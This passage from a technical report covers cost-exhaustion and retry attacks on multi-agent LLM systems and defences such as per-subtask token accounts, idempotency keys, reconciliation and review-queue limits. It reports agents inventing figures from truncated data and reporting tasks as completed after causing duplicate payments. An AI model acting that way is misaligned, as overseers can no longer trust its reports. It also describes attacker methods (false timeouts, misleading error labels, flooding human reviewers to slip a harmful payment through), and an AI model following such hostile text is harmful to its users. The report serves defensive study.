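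### How Bounded Autonomy divides the allowance

Chen and colleagues, who ran the false-timeout experiments used in the cost estimate, published a defence called Bounded Autonomy in November 2026. It combines a cap for the whole run with a separate account for each subtask. A trusted program, the host, keeps the accounts. All model and tool calls pass through the host's gateway, and the agent has no credentials to bypass it.

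1. **Freeze the task graph.** Before the run, the host builds a graph of subtasks from templates for the kinds of task it supports. Each subtask has a list of permitted tools, a list of subtasks that come first, a test of completion and a budget account. The agent may replan freely within a subtask but can't create another one with a budget.
2. **Verify completion.** The host checks the business records itself, for example to see whether an order really shows as cancelled. If the test succeeds, it issues a certificate that is valid only for this run and this graph. A tool's reply of "completed" doesn't count, and the agent can't see the test. The certificate unlocks the next subtask, which receives a short list of facts instead of the whole conversation.
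3. **Grant one budget per subtask.** The subtask receives its tokens when it first starts. Retries, restarts, new plans and renamed agents don't bring a second grant.
4. **Reserve before each call.** The gateway counts the input tokens, adds the maximum output and sets that amount aside. If the account can't cover it, the call doesn't take place.
5. **Settle after each call.** The gateway charges the actual use and returns the rest to the account. If it doesn't know whether a call went through, it keeps the reservation and does not send the call again.
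6. **Recover from one pool.** When a subtask runs out of tokens, sets off a loop alarm or meets a transient failure, the host freezes it. It can resume only with tokens from a recovery pool, a fixed allowance for all recovery attempts in the run. In the experiments, this was 10 percent of the cap with at most three attempts per run. Before each attempt, the host finds out whether the interrupted action took effect, so that it doesn't issue a refund twice.

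The budgets come from normal runs. Let cᵢ be the tokens that call i used and qⱼ the amount reserved for call j. The credit that a subtask needs is the largest value of

c₁ + c₂ + … + cⱼ₋₁ + qⱼ

over all its calls, because the account has to cover each reservation on top of what the subtask has already spent. For each normal task, Chen and colleagues took the most demanding subtask, then chose a value that covered 95 percent of tasks. They corrected it by testing the estimate on tasks they had left out, and added 2 percent. With their settings, the correction requires at least 19 normal tasks, so the operator of a new system has to collect that many runs first. It is an empirical correction and doesn't guarantee that a given share of future tasks will fit.

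### Why the total stays below the cap

At every moment, each token of the cap H is in exactly one of five places:

H = S + P + A₁ + A₂ + A₃.

S stands for settled use and P for reservations that are still open. A₁ is the unspent credit in the subtask accounts, A₂ the ordinary credit that no subtask has received yet, and A₃ the recovery pool. Tokens reach S only by way of P, and none of the five amounts can be negative. If no call uses more than its reservation, total use therefore satisfies

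S ≤ H,

however many failures the attacker causes. The condition depends on accurate token counts and on a model provider that enforces the output maximum. If a provider reports more than the reserved amount, the gateway ends the run, and the guarantee doesn't cover that run.

The ledger for the supplier report has a cap of 300,000 tokens, divided into a pool of 30,000 and 90,000 for each of three subtasks. The orchestrator's calls count against the subtask they serve. Each call reserves 4,000 output tokens and uses 300 of them.

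| Moment | Settled | Reserved | Subtask accounts | Not yet granted | Recovery pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 270,000 | 30,000 |
| The news subtask is complete | 50,500 | 0 | 0 | 219,500 | 30,000 |
| The delivery subtask gets its budget | 50,500 | 0 | 90,000 | 129,500 | 30,000 |
| The gateway reserves the orchestrator's call | 50,500 | 13,500 | 76,500 | 129,500 | 30,000 |
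| The gateway settles that call | 60,300 | 0 | 80,200 | 129,500 | 30,000 |

Each row adds up to 300,000 tokens. When the database fails, the database agent gets six turns before its account has too few tokens for a seventh. A recovery attempt allows two more. The host then closes the subtask, and the writing agent still has its own 90,000 tokens.

| Design | Input tokens in the outage | Cost | Result |
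|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | 3,288,500 | $9.87 | No report |
| Separate limits and three restarts | 13,154,000 | $39.46 | No report |
| One shared allowance | 394,500 | $1.18 | No report |
| Subtask accounts and a recovery pool | 225,000 | $0.68 | A report without delivery figures |

The last result depends on the task graph. In Bounded Autonomy, an incomplete subtask doesn't unlock the ones that follow, so the writing agent would wait for delivery figures that never arrive. The graph can accept one of several branches as a precondition, but the operator has to include a branch in which the host confirms from the gateway's log that the database is unavailable and the report goes out with a notice.

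Reservations also leave some credit unusable. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 output tokens per call with one model and 32,000 with the other. A subtask with 15,000 tokens left could not make even a short call, because the host doesn't lower the maximum to fit.

### What the defence saved

The researchers tested Bounded Autonomy and the undefended agent on the same 127 tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench, using the same two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The undefended agent had the same task graph but no certificates, budgets, gateway or recovery pool. The table gives the results for the heaviest setting of each attack.

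| Attack | Tokens saved, Qwen | Task success without and with the defence, Qwen | Tokens saved, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2% | 76% and 76% | 1.4% |
| Four false timeouts | 5.1% | 43% and 48% | About 8% |
| Misleading text that stays in the history | 22.5% | 57% and 43% | About 14% |
| One oversized tool result | 76.9% | 3 points lower with the defence | About 74% |

The defence added almost no overhead in normal operation and worked very well against oversized results. It saved little against false timeouts, removing about 30 percent of the tokens they added with Qwen. This is partly because the timeouts had added so few tokens, and probably also because budgets must fit the most demanding subtask, which leaves room for several retries in an easier one. Four errors per task are also too few to test the cap itself.

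Under timeouts, the defended agent completed about six more of the 127 tasks than the undefended one, which could be chance, and with DeepSeek it succeeded less often under the heaviest errors. Under misleading text, it completed about 18 fewer tasks with Qwen. The defence reduced the tokens used per successful task from about 508,000 to 432,000 under the heaviest timeouts, but increased them slightly under misleading text, from 482,000 to 495,000. An operator who reruns failed tasks would therefore have saved no tokens in that setting.

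The recovery pool substantially raises the task success rate. Across all levels of the timeout attack with Qwen, 55 percent of tasks succeeded with the pool and 31 percent under the same defence without it. The difference was larger for misleading text (58 against 21 percent) and oversized results (64 against 23 percent). These results show that a hard cap alone, with one-time budgets and no recovery pool, would stop many tasks that could still finish.

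Agents eventually completed 59 percent of the subtasks that entered recovery under false timeouts. Recovery used only 32 percent of the pool's tokens, and a larger pool would probably not have helped much because the gateway ended many attempts when the failures continued.

### When the graph or the records are wrong

A frozen graph suits work that repeats. If the database agent discovers that the supplier has two numbers after a merger, it can add a query within the delivery subtask. But if the news search turns up a lawsuit and the report needs a legal review, the graph has no subtask for that review. The host can only leave the review out or ask a person to start another run with its own cap. A system for open-ended research would face such cases constantly, and writing a template for each would be impractical.

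Like the progress measure for loop detection, verified completion needs records that the attacker can't alter. A customer-service task usually has such a record, such as the order's status, and the delivery subtask has the manufacturer's invoices. The news subtask has no authoritative record. A program can count articles and check their dates, but a supplier could meet that test by publishing a few press releases.

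Someone who controls the records could falsify them to make the host certify unfinished work or withhold certificates until the run stops. Neither would let total use exceed the cap H, because certificates only release credit already included in H. The cap depends on the gateway and the token counts, so these should get the strictest protection. An extension that can call a model directly with its own credentials bypasses both.

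The cap also covers only model tokens. Chen and colleagues limited each run to 400 tool calls. If each call cost three dollars, as with the accounting agent, a run could spend $1,200 on tools without using any of its token budget. An operator with expensive tools should keep the same ledger in money and reserve the price of each tool call before making it.

### The safeguards in Persistent Billable State

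*Persistent Billable State*, published in September 2026, proposes a simpler defence that needs no task graph. Before each model call, the program around the agent checks the size of the prompt, its growth, the number of tool calls and the money spent. The researchers tried strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The table shows the moderate settings applied to the database agent during an outage.

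| Check | Moderate setting | Effect in the database outage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | 50,000 tokens per session and 20,000 per turn | Stops the agent at its fifth turn |
| Growth | More than 10,000 tokens in a turn, or more than three times the first prompt and over 2,000 tokens | None, since each timeout adds only 1,500 tokens |
| Tool calls | Five turns in a row with tool calls, three calls per turn, 15 in all | Stops the agent after five turns |
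| Money | $0.10 per session | Stops the agent after four turns |

All three settings stopped all 41 recorded attacks, in which a hostile tool returned padded results containing a request to continue. The most expensive session in the wider experiments reached $3.40 at list prices, while no normal session cost more than 2.5 cents. Because the attacks were recorded, the attacker could not react to the defence. The growth check also usually stopped the attacks first, and without it most types ran for two to four more turns. A loop of short error messages never triggers that check, so these results are weak evidence of how well the settings handle failing tools.

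At the moderate setting, the limit on tool calls also cut off all 60 legitimate test workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. When the researchers tied the limit to the growth of the history instead, it no longer interrupted any of the 60, although the spending limit still stopped seven. The revised limit may, however, let through a loop that adds little text per turn.

A budget can also grow as the work advances. In a test with 24 workflows of ten steps, 13 succeeded with a fixed budget of $0.10, and 22 succeeded under a policy that began with $0.10 and released more, up to $0.16, after the host verified certain steps. The comparison doesn't show that checking progress helped, because the second policy also allowed more money. All nine workflows that the fixed budget interrupted had finished nine of their ten steps, so a slightly larger fixed budget might have done as well. Eight of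 the nine were in runs where the fixed policy went first and fewer tokens came from the cache. Identical work can therefore fit within a dollar budget one day and exceed it the next.

| Feature | Bounded Autonomy | Persistent Billable State |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One run, divided into subtasks | One session |
| Check on spending | Reserves the maximum before each call | Adds up the cost after each call and blocks the next |
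| Possible overshoot | None, if the token counts are right | The last call |
| Extra allowance | A fixed recovery pool inside the cap | None, or more after verified steps |
| Preparation | Task graph, completion tests and normal runs | Limits and a price list |

In a system with several agents, the effect of a session spending limit depends mostly on what counts as a session. If the whole supplier report is one session, the moderate limit of $0.10 stops even a normal run, which costs $0.53. If each assignment is a new session, every reassignment lets the agents spend another $0.10. An operator who adopts these checks should apply the spending limit to the whole run and base it on the measured cost of normal runs.

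Tool servers rarely provide such limits. The researchers read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public servers and related components for the Model Context Protocol. They found a working safeguard of any of the four kinds in 17, and only one of these limited cost. When they reported the problem, the maintainers of the protocol's Python kit replied that limiting what returns to the model is the host application's job.

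### Using up the budget to stop the work

A cap gives an attacker a new way to cause harm, by using up the budget before the task finishes. *Persistent Billable State* describes this tradeoff, in which an attack interrupts the work if there is a budget and runs up the bill if there isn't. Qwen's drop from 57 to 43 percent success under misleading text suggests that the problem is real. Raising the cap doesn't prevent the interruption, and it means more is spent before the task stops.

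No budget can protect a subtask whose only data source is hostile. The company that hosts the database can withhold the delivery figures whether the agents have 90,000 tokens or nine million. A good budget can, however, keep that company from stopping work that doesn't need its database.

Subtask accounts prevent one subtask's ordinary spending from using up another's budget, but one subtask can still drain a shared recovery pool. In the supplier report, the failed delivery subtask leaves 11,900 tokens in the pool. If the writing agent then meets a brief network fault, it must reserve 12,000 tokens for its first recovery call, and the whole report fails because the pool is 100 tokens short. The operator can prevent this by reserving part of the pool, and one of the three attempts, for the final subtask, but the delivery subtask then gets less help in a genuine outage. Ordinary code should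 be able to write the notice about missing figures from a template, so that it needs no tokens.

A cap on each run doesn't limit the number of runs, so the operator also needs a daily cap for each user. If 50 buyers share $100 a day for supplier reports, someone who takes over one buyer's account can start 111 runs that each use the full 90-cent cap, leaving almost nothing for the other 49 buyers. If each buyer has a separate allowance of $2 a day, the attacker can spend only that. Each buyer also needs separate rate limits and circuit breakers, because failures in one buyer's runs can trip a shared breaker and cut off the database for everyone.

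Strict isolation wastes capacity, since a buyer with ten urgent reports can't use what colleagues leave unspent. A compromise is to guarantee each buyer $1 a day, enough for one report even at its maximum cost, and put the other $50 into a common pool with a limit on how much each buyer may draw. An attacker with enough compromised accounts can still empty the pool, but can't spend the dollar guaranteed to a buyer whose account is safe.

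## Deciding whether to retry, reroute or stop

Retrying a failed step can do harm even when the run stays within its budget, for example by paying the same invoice twice. The system therefore needs a fixed procedure for choosing the next step when a tool or sub-agent reports a failure. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should apply as much of this procedure as possible, because an attacker may have written the error message that the model reads.

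### Five questions about a failure

1. **Did the operation take effect?** A query that only reads data changes nothing, so the program can skip this question. After a payment, an email or a changed record, it looks for the effect in the records of the service concerned. If the effect is there, the step is complete, even if the tool returned an error. If the outcome stays unknown, the program may repeat the operation only where the service guarantees that a repeat is harmless, and it may not switch to another tool.
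2. **Is the failure likely to clear?** If it looks transient, the program retries once or twice, with a pause before each attempt.
3. **Is there an allowed fallback?** The agents may use only a route that they had authority to use at the start or that a person has approved since.
4. **Does enough allowance remain?** The program checks tokens, money and time before every retry and every fallback, and takes the cost from the recovery pool if the subtask's own budget is empty.
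5. **Is the rest of the work useful without this step?** If so, the run returns a partial result with a notice about what is missing. If a person could settle an unknown outcome or approve another route, the program asks. Otherwise it stops.

The ban on switching tools after an unknown outcome matters most for payments. If a card payment times out and the agent pays by bank transfer instead, the supplier may receive the money twice, and neither service can detect the duplicate because it has no record of the other payment.

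### A payment that times out

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. For an operation f on a state s, this means f(f(s)) = f(s). Setting an order's status to "cancelled" is idempotent because the order stays cancelled when the operation is repeated, but sending a payment is not, because repeating it sends the money again.

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to pay a $12,000 invoice. The payment goes through, but the network loses the reply, and after 30 seconds the agent gets a timeout. It would get the same timeout if the request had never arrived or if the service were still processing it.

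An idempotency key makes a retry safe here. The key is a unique label that the agent's program attaches to the request, and the service stores it with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original confirmation without sending the money again. The table counts the payments from each response to the timeout, much as *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) does.

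| Response to the timeout | Request never arrived | Payment went through, reply lost | Request still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Check the payment record and retry without a key if it is empty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Assume that the payment succeeded | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues derive a rule for when a retry is justified. Let K mean that the service guarantees protection for this key, and let W be the set of all situations that fit the evidence. A retry is justified if

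K ∨ ∀w ∈ W: (ended(w) ∧ no effect(w)),

that is, if the key protects the operation, or if the original attempt has certainly ended without an effect. An empty payment record doesn't prove the latter, because the request may still be in progress.

Capable agents make this mistake. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine live models in 25,930 episodes on simulated services for billing, email and similar tasks. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models checked the record, and they repeated the action in only 0.5 percent of episodes. When the request was still in progress, they caused a duplicate in 56 percent. An attacker who controls a connector could exploit this by holding a payment back until the agent has checked for it. Waiting longer before the check helps only if there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. With delays of up to two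 hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16 percent of episodes.

Keys worked much better. When every service accepted them, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent, and none of the 432 retries that reused the original key after such a delay caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. With automatic retries in the client software and no keys, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent.

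The program should choose the key, and the model should not be able to change it. In *RetryBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt also listed an invalid "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called the same string a "candidate recovery key". Two other models always chose correctly. A hostile error message could include a similar label.

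Keys also need to stay the same when agents replan. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and a time window. If the orchestrator gives a payment to another agent and the program recomputes the key, the key changes and no longer prevents a duplicate payment. The invoice number is a better basis because replanning doesn't change it. Services also delete old keys, after 24 hours in the *RetryBench* scenario, so someone who resumes a run after a weekend can't rely on them.

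For services without keys, Mansoor and colleagues propose a check that returns true, false or unknown, and they repeat the operation only if it returns false. In 300 runs with one live model and simulated tools, their method, which also used keys, caused fewer duplicates than plain retries. But if the result is still unknown at the end, the procedure returns an ordinary failure. An orchestrator could take this to mean that nothing happened and pay by another route, so "unknown" should reach the orchestrator as a separate result.

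### What idempotency leaves unsolved

Preventing a second payment doesn't establish whether the first one went through. Xu (2026) separated these two problems in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by interrupting a program that carries out agents' tool calls. The full version records each action in a ledger before sending it and gives it a fixed identifier that the receiving service recognises. After a crash, it asks the service what happened, a step called reconciliation. Three simpler versions lacked these safeguards, and three others each lacked one part of the full version.

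Xu tested ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after the action took effect, lost replies and failed writes to the log. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two computers, one running Windows and one Linux. The trials replayed 96 stored model responses without calling a live model. The receiving service kept its own record of what actually happened. The counts below were the same on both computers.

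| Outcome | Full version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect more than once | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler version |
| The action took effect but the program had no final record of it | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger functions |
| The program recovered without help | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger functions |
| The program could not tell whether the action had happened | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |

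Without reconciliation, the program caused no duplicates, but after a crash it couldn't determine the outcome of any action. In the payment example, the supplier would get its $12,000 once, but the accounts department wouldn't know whether the invoice was still open. A follow-up test with lost and delayed replies showed the same pattern.

The safeguards cut the program's speed on Linux from 319 actions per second in the simplest version to 42 in the full version. Few agents act that often, so reduced availability is probably a more serious problem. The full version marks an action as complete only if evidence of it has been stored, and when Xu made writing the evidence fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Someone who can fill the log's disk could block work this way.

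Xu wrote both the program and the receiving service, and all trials derive from 24 constructed cases, so the matching counts on the two computers don't independently confirm the result. The service also honoured every key and returned accurate answers. A hostile payment provider might do neither, in which case only an outside record, such as a bank statement, can show what happened.

### Which failures a retry repairs

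Even when a retry is safe, it may be useless. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced five kinds of failure into a chain of arithmetic steps and ran a live model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, through the chain 30 times for each kind. The model reached the right result in every run with a tool error, in 30 percent of runs with ambiguous delegation (an instruction that left the required operation unclear), and in none with polluted context (wrong information in the text the model works from).

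Retrying did not repair the polluted context, because the wrong information was still there on the next attempt. The tool errors were easy to overcome because the model could do the arithmetic itself. A database agent can't work out delivery figures that way. When the researchers presented the same calculation as a loan approval, success after tool errors fell to 70 percent, and every run with polluted context still failed.

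In a further 180 runs, the model repaired 67 percent of the hidden failures when it received the correct value from the previous step, but only 8 percent when it had to find the error alone. An orchestrator that suspects bad data should therefore return to the last result that a program has verified, rather than ask the same agent to retry with the same history. The experiment used a single agent, with the failures written into its prompts, so it simulated coordination problems rather than testing a real team.

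*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* tests a policy that matches the response to the type of failure. After a timeout, it retries the tool or substitutes another. After a rejected argument, it corrects the argument, and after an outdated result, it fetches the data again. When the recovery budget runs out, it returns a partial result with a notice if that is safe. Otherwise, it asks for help or stops.

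| Experiment | Live model? | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing orchestrator, main comparison | No | 9,000 | Success in 98.8% with matched responses, 94.5% with retries only, 93.8% with full replanning |
| Self-healing orchestrator, one recovery attempt allowed | No | 1,800 | 94.0%, 85.3% and 88.2% |
| Self-healing orchestrator, live comparison | Yes, with simulated tools | 90 | 100% with all three |
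| *OrchestraBench*, arithmetic | Yes, with failures written into prompts | 150 | 100% after tool errors, 30% after ambiguous delegation, 0% after polluted context |
| *OrchestraBench*, loan approval | Yes, with failures written into prompts | 150 | 70%, 40% and 0% |

The simulations support matching the response to the type of failure, especially when few attempts are available. In a separate test, removing the component that identifies the failure type lowered success from 99.3 to 95.7 percent. But the live runs showed no advantage because every method solved every task.

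The simulated success rates would also be too high for a deliberate outage, because the simulator draws new faults for each recovery attempt, so a second try often works by chance. Even so, the self-healing policy had its lowest success rate, 75.3 percent, when tools were unavailable.

### How a stopped loop can leave a false answer

When a limit ends a loop, the model usually still writes a final answer, or another agent works with whatever the loop collected. If the database returned 12 of the 24 months of delivery data before it failed, the writing agent may present their total as covering two years.

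Kaynar and colleagues measured how often agents state such results as fact. Their test bed, RetryRealistic, gives agents a real file system, working databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Four live models worked on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, in 2,100 runs with a planned fault. The agents gave the right answer in 45.6 percent of runs, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1 percent, and asserted wrong or unsupported values in 17.3 percent. DeepSeek-V4 invented answers least often and the small model Llama-3.1-8B most often.

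Agents invented answers most often when the data was incomplete. They did so in 38.3 percent of runs with partial results, compared with 15.3 percent when the system denied them permission. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000; the correct figure was $48,750. In a second test that varied only the content of the faulty response, agents invented answers in 35.2 percent of runs with partial data, 19.8 percent with an empty result, and 16.0 percent with a plain statement that the data was unavailable.

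A program that closes a subtask should therefore give the next agent a plain statement that the data is missing, and withhold unverified fragments. Instructing agents to be honest lowered the overall rate of invented answers from 17.3 to 13.7 percent but didn't help with partial data, because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that checks an agent's work against its tool results. After an error appears, a second, stronger model reviews each step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code looks for the main figures in the tool results and recalculates sums and averages where it can. A model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent may revise its answer once.

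With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and invented ones fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. Checking the figures with code was important. An early version asked a model whether each answer was invented, and of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took about 11 steps, so operators have to budget for those calls.

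The monitor helped much less with partial data, where invented answers fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. A truncated table produces no error for the monitor to detect, and a total calculated from truncated rows matches the rows the agent received. For the supplier report, the code also has to check that all 24 months are present.

### What a stopped run should hand over

Stopping the orchestrator may not stop its sub-agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that an orchestrator pass the shutdown on to its sub-agents and that every agent have a time limit in case this fails. The gateway should also block new calls and find out what happened to requests already under way.

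It can then write a handover with four parts:

- **Completed work**, with its sources and the checks it has passed, so that nobody has to repeat it.
- **Unknown side effects**, meaning every operation that may or may not have happened. Each entry needs the time, the amount, the key if there is one, and a way to find out.
- **Resources used**, including recovery attempts, so that a restart continues with the old allowance.
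- **Evidence of the failure**, such as the calls, error codes and times, and any fallback that the program refused. The text of error messages belongs in a separate field marked as untrusted.

The handover shouldn't come from the agents, and neither should the event record used to detect loops. In the main experiment of *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, agents caused at least one duplicate in 1,279 episodes and reported the task as completed in 90 percent of them. Li notes that a person reading these reports would have had no reason to look further.

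### When an attacker floods the reviewers

If unknown outcomes go to a person, an attacker can cause many of them and hide a harmful request among the rest. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. The chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action at request number n is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − 25)).

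Suppose the attacker triggers 50 harmless actions first and the system sends 88 percent of them to the reviewer. The harmful action is then the 45th request the reviewer sees, and the reviewer has a 40 percent chance of missing it. If the system sends only 26 percent, the reviewer is still fresh and catches the harmful action. The attacker can overcome this too, but needs about twice as many harmless actions before the reviewer starts to miss anything.

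Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not measure it on people, but there is some evidence from real users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and attributed 80 of them partly to users who had set their agents to run without asking. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Grouping related requests reduces the load on reviewers. If a database outage stops 200 supplier reports in a day and an employee spends 15 minutes on each, they take 50 hours in total. Handling the outage as a single case might take less than an hour. The program should group requests by facts in the gateway's log, such as the service and the type of failure, because an attacker can vary the wording of the errors. One click shouldn't approve a whole group of actions, because the attacker could slip a harmful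 payment in among harmless ones. The reviewer can investigate the shared cause once and still decide on each irreversible action separately.

The queue for human review has to have limits too. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes restricting what the agents may do or requiring a second approver when there is a flood of requests. An operator can also cap the requests from each failing service and reserve reviewers' time for irreversible actions, so that requests from one source don't keep reviewers from getting to a disputed payment.

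Once requests exceed the limit, the system should stop safely and never approve the rest automatically. Turan's system could only allow an action or ask about it, so asking less often let more dangerous actions through unchecked. A program that can also refuse actions avoids this tradeoff, but an attacker can then flood it with requests to delay legitimate work.

The remaining requests should be easy to judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems that pause before a consequential action, give the reviewer structured information and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision. Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by adding known bad requests to the queue and counting how many they catch under a normal workload.

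### The supplier report, carried through to a safe stop

The contract renewal is due tomorrow, and the company that hosts the purchasing database makes every query about the supplier time out. The same company hosts the backup copy. The last export doesn't cover the relevant period, but the plan allows the database agent to order a new export for $25.

| Event | Assessment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
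| The delivery query times out | It only reads data, and the failure may clear | Retry twice, with pauses |
| Both retries time out | The backup copy is an approved source | Reroute to the backup copy |
| The backup copy times out twice | The plan permits one order for a new export | Order the export |
| The order times out | The service has no keys and no list of orders, so the outcome is unknown | Do not order again; record the order as unknown |
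| The orchestrator proposes the supplier's own figures | Nobody has approved them as evidence of deliveries | Refuse |
| No allowed route is left | The news section is useful on its own | Close the delivery subtask and return a partial report |

Code handles the repeated queries, so the database agent needs only four turns, as in a normal run. The orchestrator needs one extra cycle because of the refused proposal. With the token counts used earlier, the run uses 193,500 input tokens and costs 58 cents instead of 53, plus $25 if the order went through.

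The writing agent receives the news and a fixed notice that the delivery figures are unavailable. Before the report goes out, code checks that it contains no delivery or defect figures. The handover then looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Completed work | News section, with links to its sources |
| Unknown side effects | One export order for $25, with the time of the request; the hosting company or its next invoice can confirm it |
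| Resources used | 193,500 input tokens, $0.58, and possibly $25 |
| Evidence of the failure | Three timeouts from the database, two from the backup copy, one from the order service; one refused proposal |

The buyer can ask the warehouse for its own delivery records or extend the old contract by a month. The database administrator gets one case covering all affected reports. If the log shows that queries about other suppliers still work, the administrator has reason to suspect that someone is deliberately blocking queries about this one.

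The export may still arrive after the run has stopped. The gateway should store it and tell the buyer, who can start a new run. If a late reply restarted the agents automatically, the hosting company could trigger another round of failures whenever it liked.
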